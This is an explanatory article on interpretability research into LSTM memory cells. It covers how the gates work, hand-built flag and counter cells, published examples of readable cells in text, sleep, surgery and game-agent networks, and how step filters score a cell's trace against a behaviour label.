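# Finding interpretable memory cells in LSTMs with step and gradient filters

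## What is an LSTM memory cell, and how can one follow a behaviour?

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network for data that arrive in order, such as the characters of a text or the sensor readings of a robot. It carries information forward in memory cells, which each hold one number that changes from step to step. In some trained networks, a cell's number tracks something a person can name, such as whether the current character is inside a quotation. Researchers look for such cells to learn what a network keeps in memory. They can inspect a handful of cells by eye, but they need a rule to search through hundreds. A step filter keeps the cells whose value crosses a threshold when a behaviour starts and crosses back when it ends. A gradient filter keeps the cells whose value rises or falls faster than a set rate over an interval ("gradient" here means slope over time,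 not the derivative used in training).

Transformers have displaced LSTMs in large language models, but small LSTMs still control machines. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (August 2025) describes the network that keeps the humanoid robot Digit upright as an LSTM with fewer than one million parameters. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a 64-cell LSTM to fly a drone around outdoor obstacles, and *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) uses an LSTM to make a $300 four-legged robot walk.

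### From recurrent networks to the LSTM

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it combines the new input with the hidden state, a list of numbers from the previous step, to produce a new hidden state. The rest of the network uses this new state to make a prediction or choose an action. The network combines the input and hidden state using the same weights at every step, and training adjusts these weights.

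The simplest recurrent networks are hard to train over long delays. If a mistake at step 100 comes from failing to remember something from step 1, the error signal has to travel back through the steps between, and each step multiplies it by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal is left after 100 steps. With a factor above 1, the signal grows exponentially. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) addressed this with a unit that feeds back into itself through a fixed weight of 1.0, so that both the stored value and the error signal pass through time unchanged.

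Such a unit is of little use without control over what enters and leaves it. The same incoming weight would have to store some inputs and ignore others, and the same outgoing weight would have to release the stored value at some times and withhold it at others. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore put an input gate before the unit and an output gate after it, and called the combination a memory cell. Their networks bridged delays of more than 1,000 steps on artificial tasks.

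The 1997 cell had no way to reset its value. On a continuous stream with no marked ends, that value could grow until the network broke down. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) fixed this in *Learning to Forget* by adding a third gate, the forget gate. Researchers now use "LSTM" to mean this three-gate version.

### The update equations

At step t the network receives an input xₜ and has kept two lists from the previous step, the cell state cₜ₋₁ and the hidden state hₜ₋₁. It then computes:

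```
forget gate     fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
input gate      iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
output gate     oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
candidate       gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)
cell state      cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
hidden state    hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)
```

The W's are tables of learned weights for the input, the U's are tables of learned weights for the previous hidden state, and the b's are learned constants called biases. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and tanh turns it into a value between −1 and 1. The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so each memory cell has its own value of f, i, o and g.

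In the fifth line, which matters most here, a cell's new value is its old value times f, plus the candidate times i. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value the cell keeps (1 keeps everything and 0 clears it, the opposite of what the name suggests), and the input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added. The output gate acts only in the last line, where it sets how much of the cell's value reaches the rest of the network. All the gates take hₜ₋₁, the outputs of every cell in the layer, as input, so one cell's value can open or close another cell's gates.

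### Three cells worked by hand

The simplest useful cell is a flag that switches to 1 when a behaviour starts. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays at 1, so the cell holds its value until the behaviour ends. At that point the forget gate drops to 0, which resets the cell to 0.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, remark that it is a simple exercise to write down weights for a cell that tracks whether it is inside a quoted string. The exercise has one catch, which is that the same mark opens and closes the quotation. Let q be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, let h be the cell's own previous output, and keep the output gate at 1. These settings work:

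```
f = σ(10 − 20q)
i = σ(−10 + 20q − 40h)
g = tanh(3q)
```

On the text a"no"b the cell behaves as follows, with values rounded to whole numbers.

| Character | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| " | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| " | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the second quotation mark, the term −40h keeps the input gate shut, because the cell is already on and its output h is about 0.76. The cell therefore clears without writing a new 1. The rounded values don't show that the flag decays slightly inside a quotation, because σ never quite reaches 1. Here σ(10) is about 0.99995, so the flag would lose about 4 per cent of its value over 1,000 characters.

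An LSTM cell acts as a counter when its forget and input gates are both 1 and its candidate is 0.1 for as long as the behaviour lasts. The cell gains 0.1 per step and reaches 0.7 after seven steps, so anyone who knows the step size can read the elapsed time from its value. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) give the remaining settings in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*: a negative candidate counts down, an input gate at 0 with a forget gate at 1 holds the count, and both gates at 0 reset it. A counter is sensitive to its forget gate. With that gate at 0.99 instead of 1, the cell still reaches 0.68 after seven steps, but after 100 steps it reaches only 6.3 instead of 10. Its trace flattens over time and never passes 10.

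The third cell, a leaky memory, receives a 1 at some event and then nothing more, while its forget gate stays at 0.99. After t steps its value is 0.99ᵗ, which falls to one half at about step 69. In *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) derived the general rule that the value shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.72, every T = −1/ln f steps. For f = 0.99, T is about 99.5. The derivation assumes that the input falls to zero after the event and that nothing leaks in through the hidden state. Neither assumption holds in a working network, so for trained networks they estimated T from each cell's average forget gate over test text. The half-life rises steeply as the forget gate approaches 1, from less than seven steps at 0.9 to 693 at 0.999.

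Karpathy and colleagues counted a gate as saturated when its value was above 0.9. They found several cells whose forget gates were almost always saturated, and described these cells as nearly perfect integrators. Some may be, but a cell whose forget gate stays just above 0.9 can lose half of its stored value in seven steps, so the cut-off alone is not enough to identify cells with long memories.

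A single cell can record that something is happening now or how much time has passed, but trained networks do not necessarily use cells this way. Some learn something close to a counter. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs with ten cells to accept strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, and found cells whose values rose during the a's and fell during the b's. The gates did not fully saturate, so the steps up and down differed slightly in size. Networks trained on strings with up to 100 a's counted correctly up to 256, then began to make mistakes. In *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018), the cell state of another trained LSTM changed by a nearly constant amount, about 0.4, on each a.

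Both tasks, though, require exact counting and little else. A drone avoiding obstacles may need only a rough estimate of elapsed time, and its network could spread that estimate over dozens of cells, none of which tracks time recognisably on its own. The gates act on each cell separately, which gives some reason to expect readable single cells, but training does not reward readability.

### Why researchers usually read the cell state

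One can record two numbers for each memory cell, its value c and its gated output h, and the choice affects what a filter will find. Suppose the flag's cell value c stays at 1 while its output gate goes from open to shut to open. Its output h then runs 0.76, 0, 0.76, and a filter that looks for one switch on and one switch off would reject it. This situation is not rare, since Karpathy and colleagues found no cell whose output gate was consistently open or consistently shut.

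The tanh in the last equation causes a second problem, this time for counters. Between step 30 and step 40 the counter above climbs from 3.0 to 4.0, but with the output gate fully open its hidden value moves only from 0.995 to 0.999. In the experiments of *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024), also on strings of matched a's and b's, the hidden state ran up against its limits too soon to preserve the count, while the cell state has no such limit. (Karpathy and colleagues coloured their text by tanh(c), which removes the output gate from the picture but keeps the squashing.)

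In practice, researchers have mostly preferred the cell state. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a visual tool that can display either list, and reported from experience, without a measured comparison, that the cell states were easier to work with. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained simple readout models on the cell state of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, then altered that state to change the agent's behaviour.

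The argument for studying the hidden state is that the rest of the network receives only that from the LSTM. While a cell's output gate is closed, even a perfect flag stored in the cell has no effect on the rest of the network. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) chose LSTMs for a simulated drone partly because a separate cell state helps with analysing memory, yet they fitted their probes to the hidden state. The cell state is the better record of what a network stores, but a cell trace cannot show whether the network uses that information.

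### What a search needs

A search needs three things: cell traces, behaviour labels and a rule for a match.

A cell trace is the sequence of values that one memory cell takes over an episode or a text. To get the traces, a researcher runs the trained network with its weights fixed and saves the cell state at every step. For N cells and T steps, this gives a table of N rows and T columns.

A behaviour label is a second record of the same length, with a 1 at each step where the behaviour or event is happening and a 0 elsewhere. For text, a short program can often produce the label, for example by marking every character between quotation marks. For an agent, the label may come from the simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning under Mixed Observability* (2022) plots single memory cells and shades the steps that a simulated walking robot spends inside a certain area, the only place from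 which it can see which side its goal is on. The cells behave differently there depending on the goal's side, though this comparison was made by eye and covers only a few cells and four episodes.

Cell values and behaviour labels need to be aligned carefully. The value cₜ already includes the input at step t, and the agent's action at step t is computed from hₜ, so the consequences of that action reach the cell only at step t + 1 or later. A label that is one step off can make a cell seem to predict an event when it only responds to it. Behaviours also vary in length, so traces that line up at the start of a behaviour will not in general line up at its end. For this reason, *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), which studies agents that gather food from one patch after another, aligns the LSTM traces once to when the agent enters a patch and once to when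 it leaves.

The name of a behaviour can be ambiguous. In Conrad and colleagues' experiments, a supervisor sometimes takes over the steering for a stretch of steps, while the LSTM keeps updating and outputting turns that the drone does not fly. "Turning left" could then mean either the turn the LSTM outputs or the turn the drone flies. A cell might match only one of these labels, so the researcher has to decide which is meant before starting the search.

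The rule takes a trace and a label and returns either a yes or no, or a match score, which measures how well the two agree. In the tool by Strobelt and colleagues, the user supplies most of the rule by marking a stretch of text and setting a threshold. The tool then picks out the cells that fit and looks for other passages where those cells show a similar pattern. Step and gradient filters need no manual marking and run over every cell and every label.

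Even a small LSTM produces many cell values. The navigation agent of Conrad and colleagues has only 64 cells in its steering LSTM and trains on episodes of at most 500 steps, but one full episode yields 32,000 values. The largest one-layer LSTM of Karpathy and colleagues had 512 cells, which produce about 150 million values over a test text of about 300,000 characters. The language model that Mahto and colleagues studied had 2,700 cells in three layers. If a researcher checks every cell for 20 behaviours, accepts cells that fall as well as cells that rise, and tries ten thresholds, that makes 25,600 comparisons for the steering LSTM and just over a million for the language model. With so many comparisons, some traces will fit a label by chance.

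## Which readable cells have researchers found by inspection?

Researchers first searched for readable cells by running a trained network over a passage, colouring each character by the value of one cell, and reading the result to see what in the text the colour tracked. Karpathy (2015) published several of these pictures that May in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei released a paper within weeks and later presented it in the workshop track of ICLR 2016, a machine learning conference.

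Until then, nobody could be sure that such cells existed outside toy examples. Karpathy and colleagues knew of no one who had found a quotation cell in a network trained on real data. Training also usually propagates errors back through only a limited number of steps, which gave some reason to doubt that it would produce one.

### Quotations, line lengths and brackets

Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in two texts, *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters, nearly all plain English) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million characters, full of brackets and indentation). They looked for readable cells in the best LSTM for each text. Going by the test losses they report, these were a three-layer network with 1,536 cells for the novel and a two-layer network with 1,024 cells for the code.

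One cell acts as a line-length counter. Its value is high at the start of a line and falls slowly with each character until the next line break. Line breaks come about every 70 characters in the copy of *War and Peace* used, so a network that tracks its position in the line can predict them better. Other cells turn on inside quotations, the brackets after an "if" in the code, or strings and comments. Another cell's value grows as the code is indented more deeply.

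The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back through only 100. No error signal could therefore have linked the passage's closing quotation mark to its opening one. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. They did not test this, but the hand-built quotation cell described earlier makes it plausible, since that cell's weights do not depend on the quotation's length.

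They also found no cell whose forget gate stayed below 0.1, which would be the opposite of the near-perfect integrators mentioned earlier. In the first layer of every model they trained, the gates spent most of their time between 0.1 and 0.9, and the researchers could not explain why. A clean flag needs gates that open and close almost completely, so the first layer might have fewer flags. They do not say which layers their readable cells came from, so we can't check this against their examples.

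The paper says only that "multiple" cells were readable. Karpathy's essay puts the figure at about 5 per cent, and adds that a large portion of the cells did nothing interpretable. In a network with 1,536 cells, 5 per cent would be about 77. But the essay does not explain how Karpathy arrived at the figure, or what would have made a cell count as unreadable. The figure is best taken as an impression formed by looking at many cells, and someone looking for other behaviours might have come up with a different number.

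For the essay's other examples, Karpathy picked four units from a network trained on Wikipedia because they looked interesting or interpretable, and noted that many others did not. The first was active inside web addresses. The second was active inside the double square brackets that mark a Wikipedia link, but only after the second bracket appeared. The third changed roughly in a straight line from the start of a link to its end, and the fourth dropped sharply after the first "w" of "www". The pictures of these units show the hidden state, not the cell state, so the output gates affect the values shown. Karpathy called many of the conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the network spreads much of its information over many units.

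Karpathy and colleagues followed up their pictures with a test of the whole network. They compared the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from only the previous 20. The LSTM did better on line breaks in the novel and on brackets in the code. For closing braces, its advantage was small when the opening brace lay within 20 characters, grew up to a distance of about 60 characters, and then slowly shrank. This is good evidence that the network uses information from more than 20 characters back, but much weaker evidence about any single cell. They point out that the line-length cell looks well suited to predicting line breaks, but they did not switch it off to see whether those predictions got worse.

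Pictures of hand-picked cells also don't show what an ordinary cell looks like. *Nested LSTMs* (2018), which studies a network with one LSTM inside the memory of another, instead plots the model's first seven cells, which are probably a fairer sample. The inner cells stay fairly steady over many characters, while the outer ones fluctuate much faster, a less striking pattern than that of a quotation detector.

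*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports experiments in which each new word generally changed almost every unit of the hidden state. A unit's visible response to a word or event is therefore not in itself a sign that the unit specialises in it. The result doesn't rule out quotation cells, because an output gate can change at every word while the cell's stored value stays the same.

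### Cells that follow sleep and surgery

The same method soon spread to recordings of people, where the interesting cells seemed to follow a bodily state or the passage of time.

To score a night's sleep, an expert divides the recording into 30-second windows and labels each one as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three other stages, from N1 (the lightest) to N3 (the deepest). In *DeepSleepNet*, Supratak, Dong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to do this from one channel of electrical signals recorded from the head. One part of the network extracts features from each window, and LSTMs then read the sequence of windows forwards and backwards. Supratak and colleagues inspected the forward LSTMs' memory cells on recordings from 62 healthy people, using the same tanh(c) colouring as Karpathy and colleagues.

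Supratak and colleagues found several cells that jumped to a positive value when the person was awake or in N1, then fell below zero during N2, N3 and REM. Other cells started high and fell slowly until the end of the recording, and others turned on during unbroken runs of N3 and REM. They don't report how many cells of each kind they found, and they show only one, a wakefulness cell, on one person's recording. They report that networks trained on different subsets of the data learned consistent features. This is some evidence that the matches aren't due to chance, since there is no particular reason to expect a chance match in one network to recur in another. However, they give no figures for this consistency, and they describe it for the model's features in general.

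Another problem is that the labels in their picture are the network's own predictions, not the expert's labels. The two agree on about 86 per cent of windows overall, but the network recognises only 59 per cent of the windows that the expert labelled N1, one of the two stages this cell is supposed to mark. The network also computes its predictions partly from these cells, so we should expect some agreement between the cells and the predictions. Comparing the cells with the expert's labels would have been a harder test.

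The slowly falling cells may measure the time since the start of the night. They could also fall steadily because they respond to the mix of sleep stages, with more deep sleep early in the night and more REM sleep later. If they do measure time, they do so over a far longer span than the error signal covered in training, much like the quotation cell. An average recording has about 945 windows, or nearly eight hours, while training followed errors back through only 25 windows, or 12.5 minutes.

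Supratak and colleagues evaluated a version of the network without its whole sequence-reading part, but did not alter any single cell. The score for N1 fell from 59.8 to 46.8 out of 100 and the score for REM from 89.3 to 82.1, while the score for N3 rose slightly. They think some of the extra mistakes occurred because this version had trained only on artificially balanced data. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that memory helps with this task, but no evidence for the interpretation of any particular cell.

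Surgery offers a clearer case of cells that rise and fall with time. Twinanda, Yengera and colleagues (2018), in *RSDNet*, trained a network to estimate how much longer an operation would last from the video of the surgeon's camera. They went through the LSTM's cells and compared their traces with the footage, using videos of gallbladder removals that the network had not trained on. They identify four cells by number:

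| Cell | What its value does | Number of videos shown |
|---|---|---|
| 410 | Rises through the operation | Not stated |
| 427 | Falls through the operation | Not stated |
| 450 | Switches near the midpoint | 4 |
| 376 | Changes sharply when the specimen bag is in view | 2 |

The numbering implies that the layer has at least 450 cells, so these four make up less than 1 per cent of it. Twinanda and colleagues present the four as examples. They mention several cells that rise or fall and several that respond to the bag, but do not say how many there are of each.

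The researchers describe cell 410 as following the progress of the operation and cell 427 as following the time remaining. Neither cell can be copying the elapsed time, because the network receives it only after the LSTM. But the LSTM receives something close to a progress signal. The part of the network that processes each image had already been trained to estimate what fraction of the operation was over, with an average error of about 15 percentage points. Cell 410 might therefore be smoothing those estimates rather than tracking elapsed time.

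Comparing operations of different lengths could help distinguish a cell that counts time from one that tracks progress through the operation, since the longest video is eight times as long as the shortest. A cell that counts seconds at a fixed rate should reach a final value four times as high after a 60-minute operation as after a 15-minute one, whereas a cell that tracks progress should reach about the same value after both. Twinanda and colleagues don't report this comparison.

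Cell 450 is the most surprising of the four. In the four videos, the halfway points fell in different phases of surgery, with different instruments in view. Twinanda and colleagues infer that no specific visual cue explains the switch, which seems reasonable. They also conclude that the cell plays an important role in deciding when half of the operation is over, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because a cell that merely followed an estimate made elsewhere in the network could produce the same four traces.

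Cell 376 changes value when the specimen bag appears, and the network's estimate of the remaining time drops too. The bag usually appears near the end of the operation, so the lower estimate makes sense. But here too, both changes could be separate responses to the same image. Testing whether the cell contributes to the drop would require holding its value fixed while the bag is in view, and Twinanda and colleagues did not intervene on any cell.

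### A case where the network has to remember

The walking robot in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning under Mixed Observability* needs memory to reach its goal reliably, whereas in the sleep and surgery networks it isn't obvious that a cell has to store the quantity its trace seems to follow. The robot's goal lies at one end of the crossbar of a T-shaped area, and the other end carries a penalty. Once the robot leaves the small region from which it can see which side the goal is on, its observations no longer indicate the side, so it has to remember it.

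That makes it much more likely, even before looking at the cells, that some will differ with the side, but it doesn't determine which ones or whether one cell is enough. The LSTM has 64 cells, and the paper plots "several" of them without explaining the choice. The plotted cells generally repeat the same pattern whenever the robot has seen the same side.

The LSTM belongs to the upper level of the agent, which chooses the next position for the robot to walk to. It updates once per chosen position, and the robot may take up to 20 steps between updates, so the cell traces in these plots are much coarser than a record of the robot's movements. The network also receives the robot's own position, so once the robot has turned left or right, a cell's value could differ between the two cases just because it tracks that position. Differences that appear while the robot is still inside the region are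 therefore more informative than those near the end of the episode. The researchers did not go on to test individual cells.

### How experts arrive at a reading

A published picture of a cell rarely shows what the researcher looked at before settling on a description. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) document that process in *DRLViz*. They built a visual tool for inspecting an agent's memory and recorded what three reinforcement learning experts did with it.

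The agent plays a task in a simulator based on the video game *Doom*. It has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order, and the episode ends if it takes one out of order. The agent's memory is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM that has no separate cell state. The memory has 128 elements, each with a value between −1 and 1. The tool displays them as a heat map with one row per element and one column per step, so a maximum-length episode of 525 steps has 67,200 values.

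Nobody can take in that many values at once, so the tool lets the user select an interval and reorder the rows by one of several scores. The main orderings are:

| Ordering | How the tool scores an element |
|---|---|
| Activation | Adds up the absolute values of the element |
| Change | Adds up the absolute differences from one step to the next |
| Stable | Uses the same differences, but puts the smallest totals first |
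| Similar | Compares the element's average inside an interval with its average outside |

The choice of ordering affects which elements an expert is likely to notice. An element that switches once from −0.8 to 0.8 and otherwise stays still has a change score of 1.6. An element that wobbles by 0.05 at every step scores 5 after 100 steps, so it ranks higher. Ordering by stability favours a flag that holds its value throughout the interval, but it equally favours an element that never changes. Ordering by activation has a similar weakness, since an element stuck at 0.9 ranks near the top. The last ordering suits flags best if the user has already chosen the right interval.

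Each expert saw a ten-minute demonstration and then explored the agent's memory for 35 minutes, with 20 recorded episodes available. The first expert was not a neutral observer, having designed both the agent and the task and helped to develop the tool. The expert selected the interval between the agent collecting the health pack and collecting the sphere, then ordered the elements by change. Two elements stood out because they stayed negative through the interval and were close to zero for the rest of the episode. The expert interpreted them as flags for having collected the health pack. But both became active four steps before the agent collected it, and at that point "about to collect the health pack" fits their activity at least as well.

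The second expert ordered the elements by stability and found one that became active when the agent first saw the health pack. The expert interpreted it as a record that the agent had seen the pack. Such a record would stay on, but the element switched off once the agent had collected both the red armour and the health pack, so "seen but still needed" would fit that episode better.

The third expert's session is the most instructive because the interpretation changed as the expert looked at more episodes. In the first episode, one element was negative until the green armour appeared, then positive for the rest of the episode, which suggested that it recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour. In another episode, the same element began near zero. The expert replayed both episodes and noticed that the first began with the red armour in view and the second with no armour in view. In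 a further episode, the green armour was visible from the start, and the element was positive throughout.

The expert now concluded that the element recorded whether the agent had seen any armour, not just the green one. This did not fully explain why the element stayed positive after the agent had collected the green armour, even with the red one still in view, so the expert added that it also recorded whether the agent had collected the green armour.

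After three episodes, the expert had changed the element's description from a simple flag to a compound one with at least three levels. The final version may be right, but the expert had adjusted it to fit the episodes it was meant to explain. A fairer check would be to write the description down, use it to predict the element's value in episodes not yet viewed, and count the mistakes. Jaunet and colleagues say that their tool cannot confirm or refute such readings, which they consider hypotheses to study by other means, such as statistics.

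Jaunet and colleagues ran one experiment that changed an agent's memory, though on a different agent with 512 memory elements and an easier task, collecting health packs to stay alive. They ranked the elements by activation, kept the top half and set the rest to zero. Over 100 episodes, the agent survived for an average of 494 steps, compared with 504 with its full memory, and collected about as many health packs, so at least half of the elements seem dispensable for that task. They do not report what happens after removing a random half, so it is hard to tell whether activation indicates which elements matter. The experiment also did not test the experts' interpretations, since it did not involve the elements the experts had described.

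The tool already displayed records from the simulator, such as when an item was in view, and users could drag these over the heat map to compare them with the elements by eye. The third expert suggested using these records to order the elements, so that the ones responding when an item came into view would be easier to find.

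## How does a step filter pick cells that switch with a behaviour?

A step filter scores every cell's trace against a behaviour label. Ranking cells by how much they change needs no label, but it cannot separate a cell that switches with the behaviour from one that switches at other times.

No published study seems to apply both a step filter and a gradient filter to an agent's memory cells. However, the parts of a step filter all appear in the literature: thresholds, on/off patterns, and scores for comparing a unit with a label. The definition below combines them into one rule.

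### From a trace to a match score

Let cₜ be the cell's value at step t, and let yₜ be the behaviour label (1 or 0) at that step. The researcher chooses a threshold θ and calls the cell "on" at every step where cₜ ≥ θ. Three counts then summarise the comparison:

```
both        = number of steps where the cell is on and yₜ = 1
cell_only   = number of steps where the cell is on and yₜ = 0
label_only  = number of steps where the cell is off and yₜ = 1

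overlap / union      = both / (both + cell_only + label_only)
precision            = both / (both + cell_only)
recall               = both / (both + label_only)
F1                   = 2·both / (2·both + cell_only + label_only)
difference of means  = (mean of cₜ where yₜ = 1) − (mean of cₜ where yₜ = 0)
```

Precision is the share of the cell's "on" time that falls inside the behaviour, and recall is the share of the behaviour during which the cell is on. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The difference of means uses the cell's raw values, so it needs no threshold. The researcher picks a score and a cut-off, and the filter keeps every cell whose score reaches the cut-off.

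There is no point in computing both F1 and the Jaccard index J (intersection over union), because F1 = 2J/(1 + J) and so the two always rank cells in the same order.

### A worked example

Suppose a behaviour is under way at steps 5 to 8 of a 12-step episode, and one cell has this trace:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
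| Behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell value | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the cell is on from step 5 to step 9, one step too long. At 0.75 it is on from step 5 to step 7, one step too short.

| Threshold | Overlap / union | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
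| 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The cell's mean is 0.825 inside the behaviour and about 0.19 outside it, so the difference of means is 0.64 at any threshold.

With a cut-off of 0.8 on overlap divided by union, the filter keeps this cell at a threshold of 0.5 and drops it at 0.75. Any threshold above 0.6 and up to 0.7 gives a perfect match. A researcher who tries many thresholds and reports the best one will therefore make cells look better than they are. It is safer to choose the threshold using some episodes and compute the score on others.

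### Setting the threshold, direction and delay

A single threshold for all cells is simple, but memory cells have different scales. A flag cell may move between 0 and 1 while a counter cell in the same layer climbs to 10. An alternative is to set each cell's threshold halfway between its mean inside the behaviour and its mean outside, which gives 0.51 in the example.

Another option is to count a fixed fraction of each cell's highest values as "on". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use this kind of threshold to compare scores for descriptions of single units in image and language models. They choose the fraction by testing several on a small set of units, which they leave out of the results, but they think it is hard to find one fraction that suits every unit. If a behaviour takes up 1 per cent of the steps and each cell counts as on for 5 per cent of them,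 overlap divided by union cannot exceed 0.2, however well the cell follows the behaviour.

Some cells mark a behaviour by switching off, or by going from zero to a negative value. To find them, the researcher flips the sign of the trace and runs the filter again. The difference of means detects both rises and falls in one run, because it is negative for a cell whose value falls.

Cells may also switch late. If a behaviour lasts L steps and the cell stays on for equally long but starts d steps late, overlap divided by union is (L − d)/(L + d). A two-step delay lowers the score to 0.33 for a four-step behaviour, but only to 0.90 for a forty-step one, so the same cut-off excludes cells for much smaller delays when behaviours are short. A researcher can allow for delay by sliding the label along by up to a few steps and taking the best score, or by ignoring a few steps after each start and end.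 Sliding doesn't help the cell in the example, because it switches on on time but switches off late. Ignoring step 9 gives it a perfect score at a threshold of 0.5.

The delay to allow depends on how slowly the cells respond. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) describes a method that takes single cells out of a trained network, feeds them an input that jumps to a new level and stays there, and measures how long each cell takes to settle. (Engineers call such an input a step, but it is unrelated to the step filter.) The settling time could guide the choice of tolerance, but only roughly, because a cell in a working network also responds to the outputs of other cells.

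### Searching text with LSTMVis

LSTMVis, the 2016 tool by Strobelt and colleagues, is the fullest published example of a step filter, although it starts from a passage of text rather than a behaviour label. It draws each cell's trace as a line above the words. The user marks a range of words and sets a threshold, and the tool returns the cells that stay at or above the threshold throughout the range. The user can also require those cells to be below the threshold one word before the range, one word after, or both.

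The paper demonstrates the step filter on the words "a little prince". The user starts with a threshold of 0.3 and raises it to 0.6, which leaves only the more strongly active cells. Requiring cells to be off at the preceding word, "of", removes those that were already on, and requiring them to be off at the full stop removes those that stay on for longer. The remaining cells are on for exactly these three words and off on either side. A cell that marked the phrase by dropping below zero would not qualify, because at a positive threshold it never counts as on.

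Three words are little evidence, so the tool looks for other passages where the same cells are on. It ranks them by how many of the selected cells stay on throughout the passage. If two passages tie, the one where fewer other cells stay on throughout comes first, and length settles any remaining ties. If the user required the cells to be off at an edge, the tool applies the same condition to the candidates. It shows the 50 best matches, with optional annotations such as parts of speech. The data sets typically have more than a million steps, so the tool scores only passages where some minimum number of the selected cells are on.

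This ranking counts overlaps between the sets of cells in two passages, while the match scores defined earlier count overlaps in time between one cell and one label. LSTMVis can therefore show that a group of cells tends to switch on together in noun phrases, even if no single cell in the group tracks noun phrases by itself.

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on artificial strings of digits and brackets, nested at most four deep, in which each digit gives the current depth. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 cells on these strings, and its cells changed value mostly at the brackets. When they selected the start of a fourth-level stretch, the tool found several cells that were on there, and the matching passages were other fourth-level stretches of varying length. The cells were also on at a nearby empty pair of brackets, which suggests that they were following the depth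 and not just responding to the digit 4.

The next network was a two-layer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text annotated with grammar. Selecting "a very marked improvement" and requiring the cells to switch off at the last word returned only noun phrases, which began with different words. Selecting "has invited" returned various unfinished verb phrases. The network had learned to predict the next word without ever seeing the grammatical annotations.

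The researchers say that the tool cannot confirm such a hypothesis, so they followed it up outside the tool. They found the set of "on" cells for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the treebank, then plotted the sets in two dimensions. The two phrase types formed largely separate groups. This is better evidence than a handful of examples, but phrase length could explain some of the separation. A cell is in the set only if it stays on for the whole phrase, so longer phrases will tend to have smaller sets, and noun phrases and verb phrases may differ in length.

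Single cells were most readable in music. Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM on about 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, and found cells that switched on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved, even when its length varied. In text and biological sequences, they could rarely interpret single cells, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. That fits Karpathy's impression that only about 5 per cent of cells were readable.

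A biologist who had trained a network to predict where proteins bind to DNA used LSTMVis mainly for debugging. The biologist noticed that one layer was using very few of its available states and that another had artefacts from a poorly aligned part of the network, and neither discovery required knowing what any particular cell meant.

The LSTMVis website had about 5,600 visitors in its first week, but over the first 300 days only about 10 per cent of users tried the online demonstration, and most of those kept to the data sets from the introductory video. Some users downloaded the tool for their own networks. Evermann, Rehse and Fettke (2016), in *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning*, trained LSTMs to predict the next event in business records, and used LSTMVis to examine one trained on a log of loan applications. They selected the event "application declined" followed by the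 end of the case. One cell's pattern there recurred at the end of other declined cases, including some where another event came between the decline and the end. They concluded that the cell appears to represent the ending of declined cases. Other cells seemed to represent single events, and one seemed to represent a sequence of three.

For this analysis, Evermann and colleagues used a small network with 16 cells per layer, instead of the 125 in their main experiments. The log has 24 types of event, so a layer had too few cells for each type to have its own. They don't report how many declined cases failed to activate the cell, or how often other cases activated it. Since every event in the log is labelled, they could have used a step filter to measure both.

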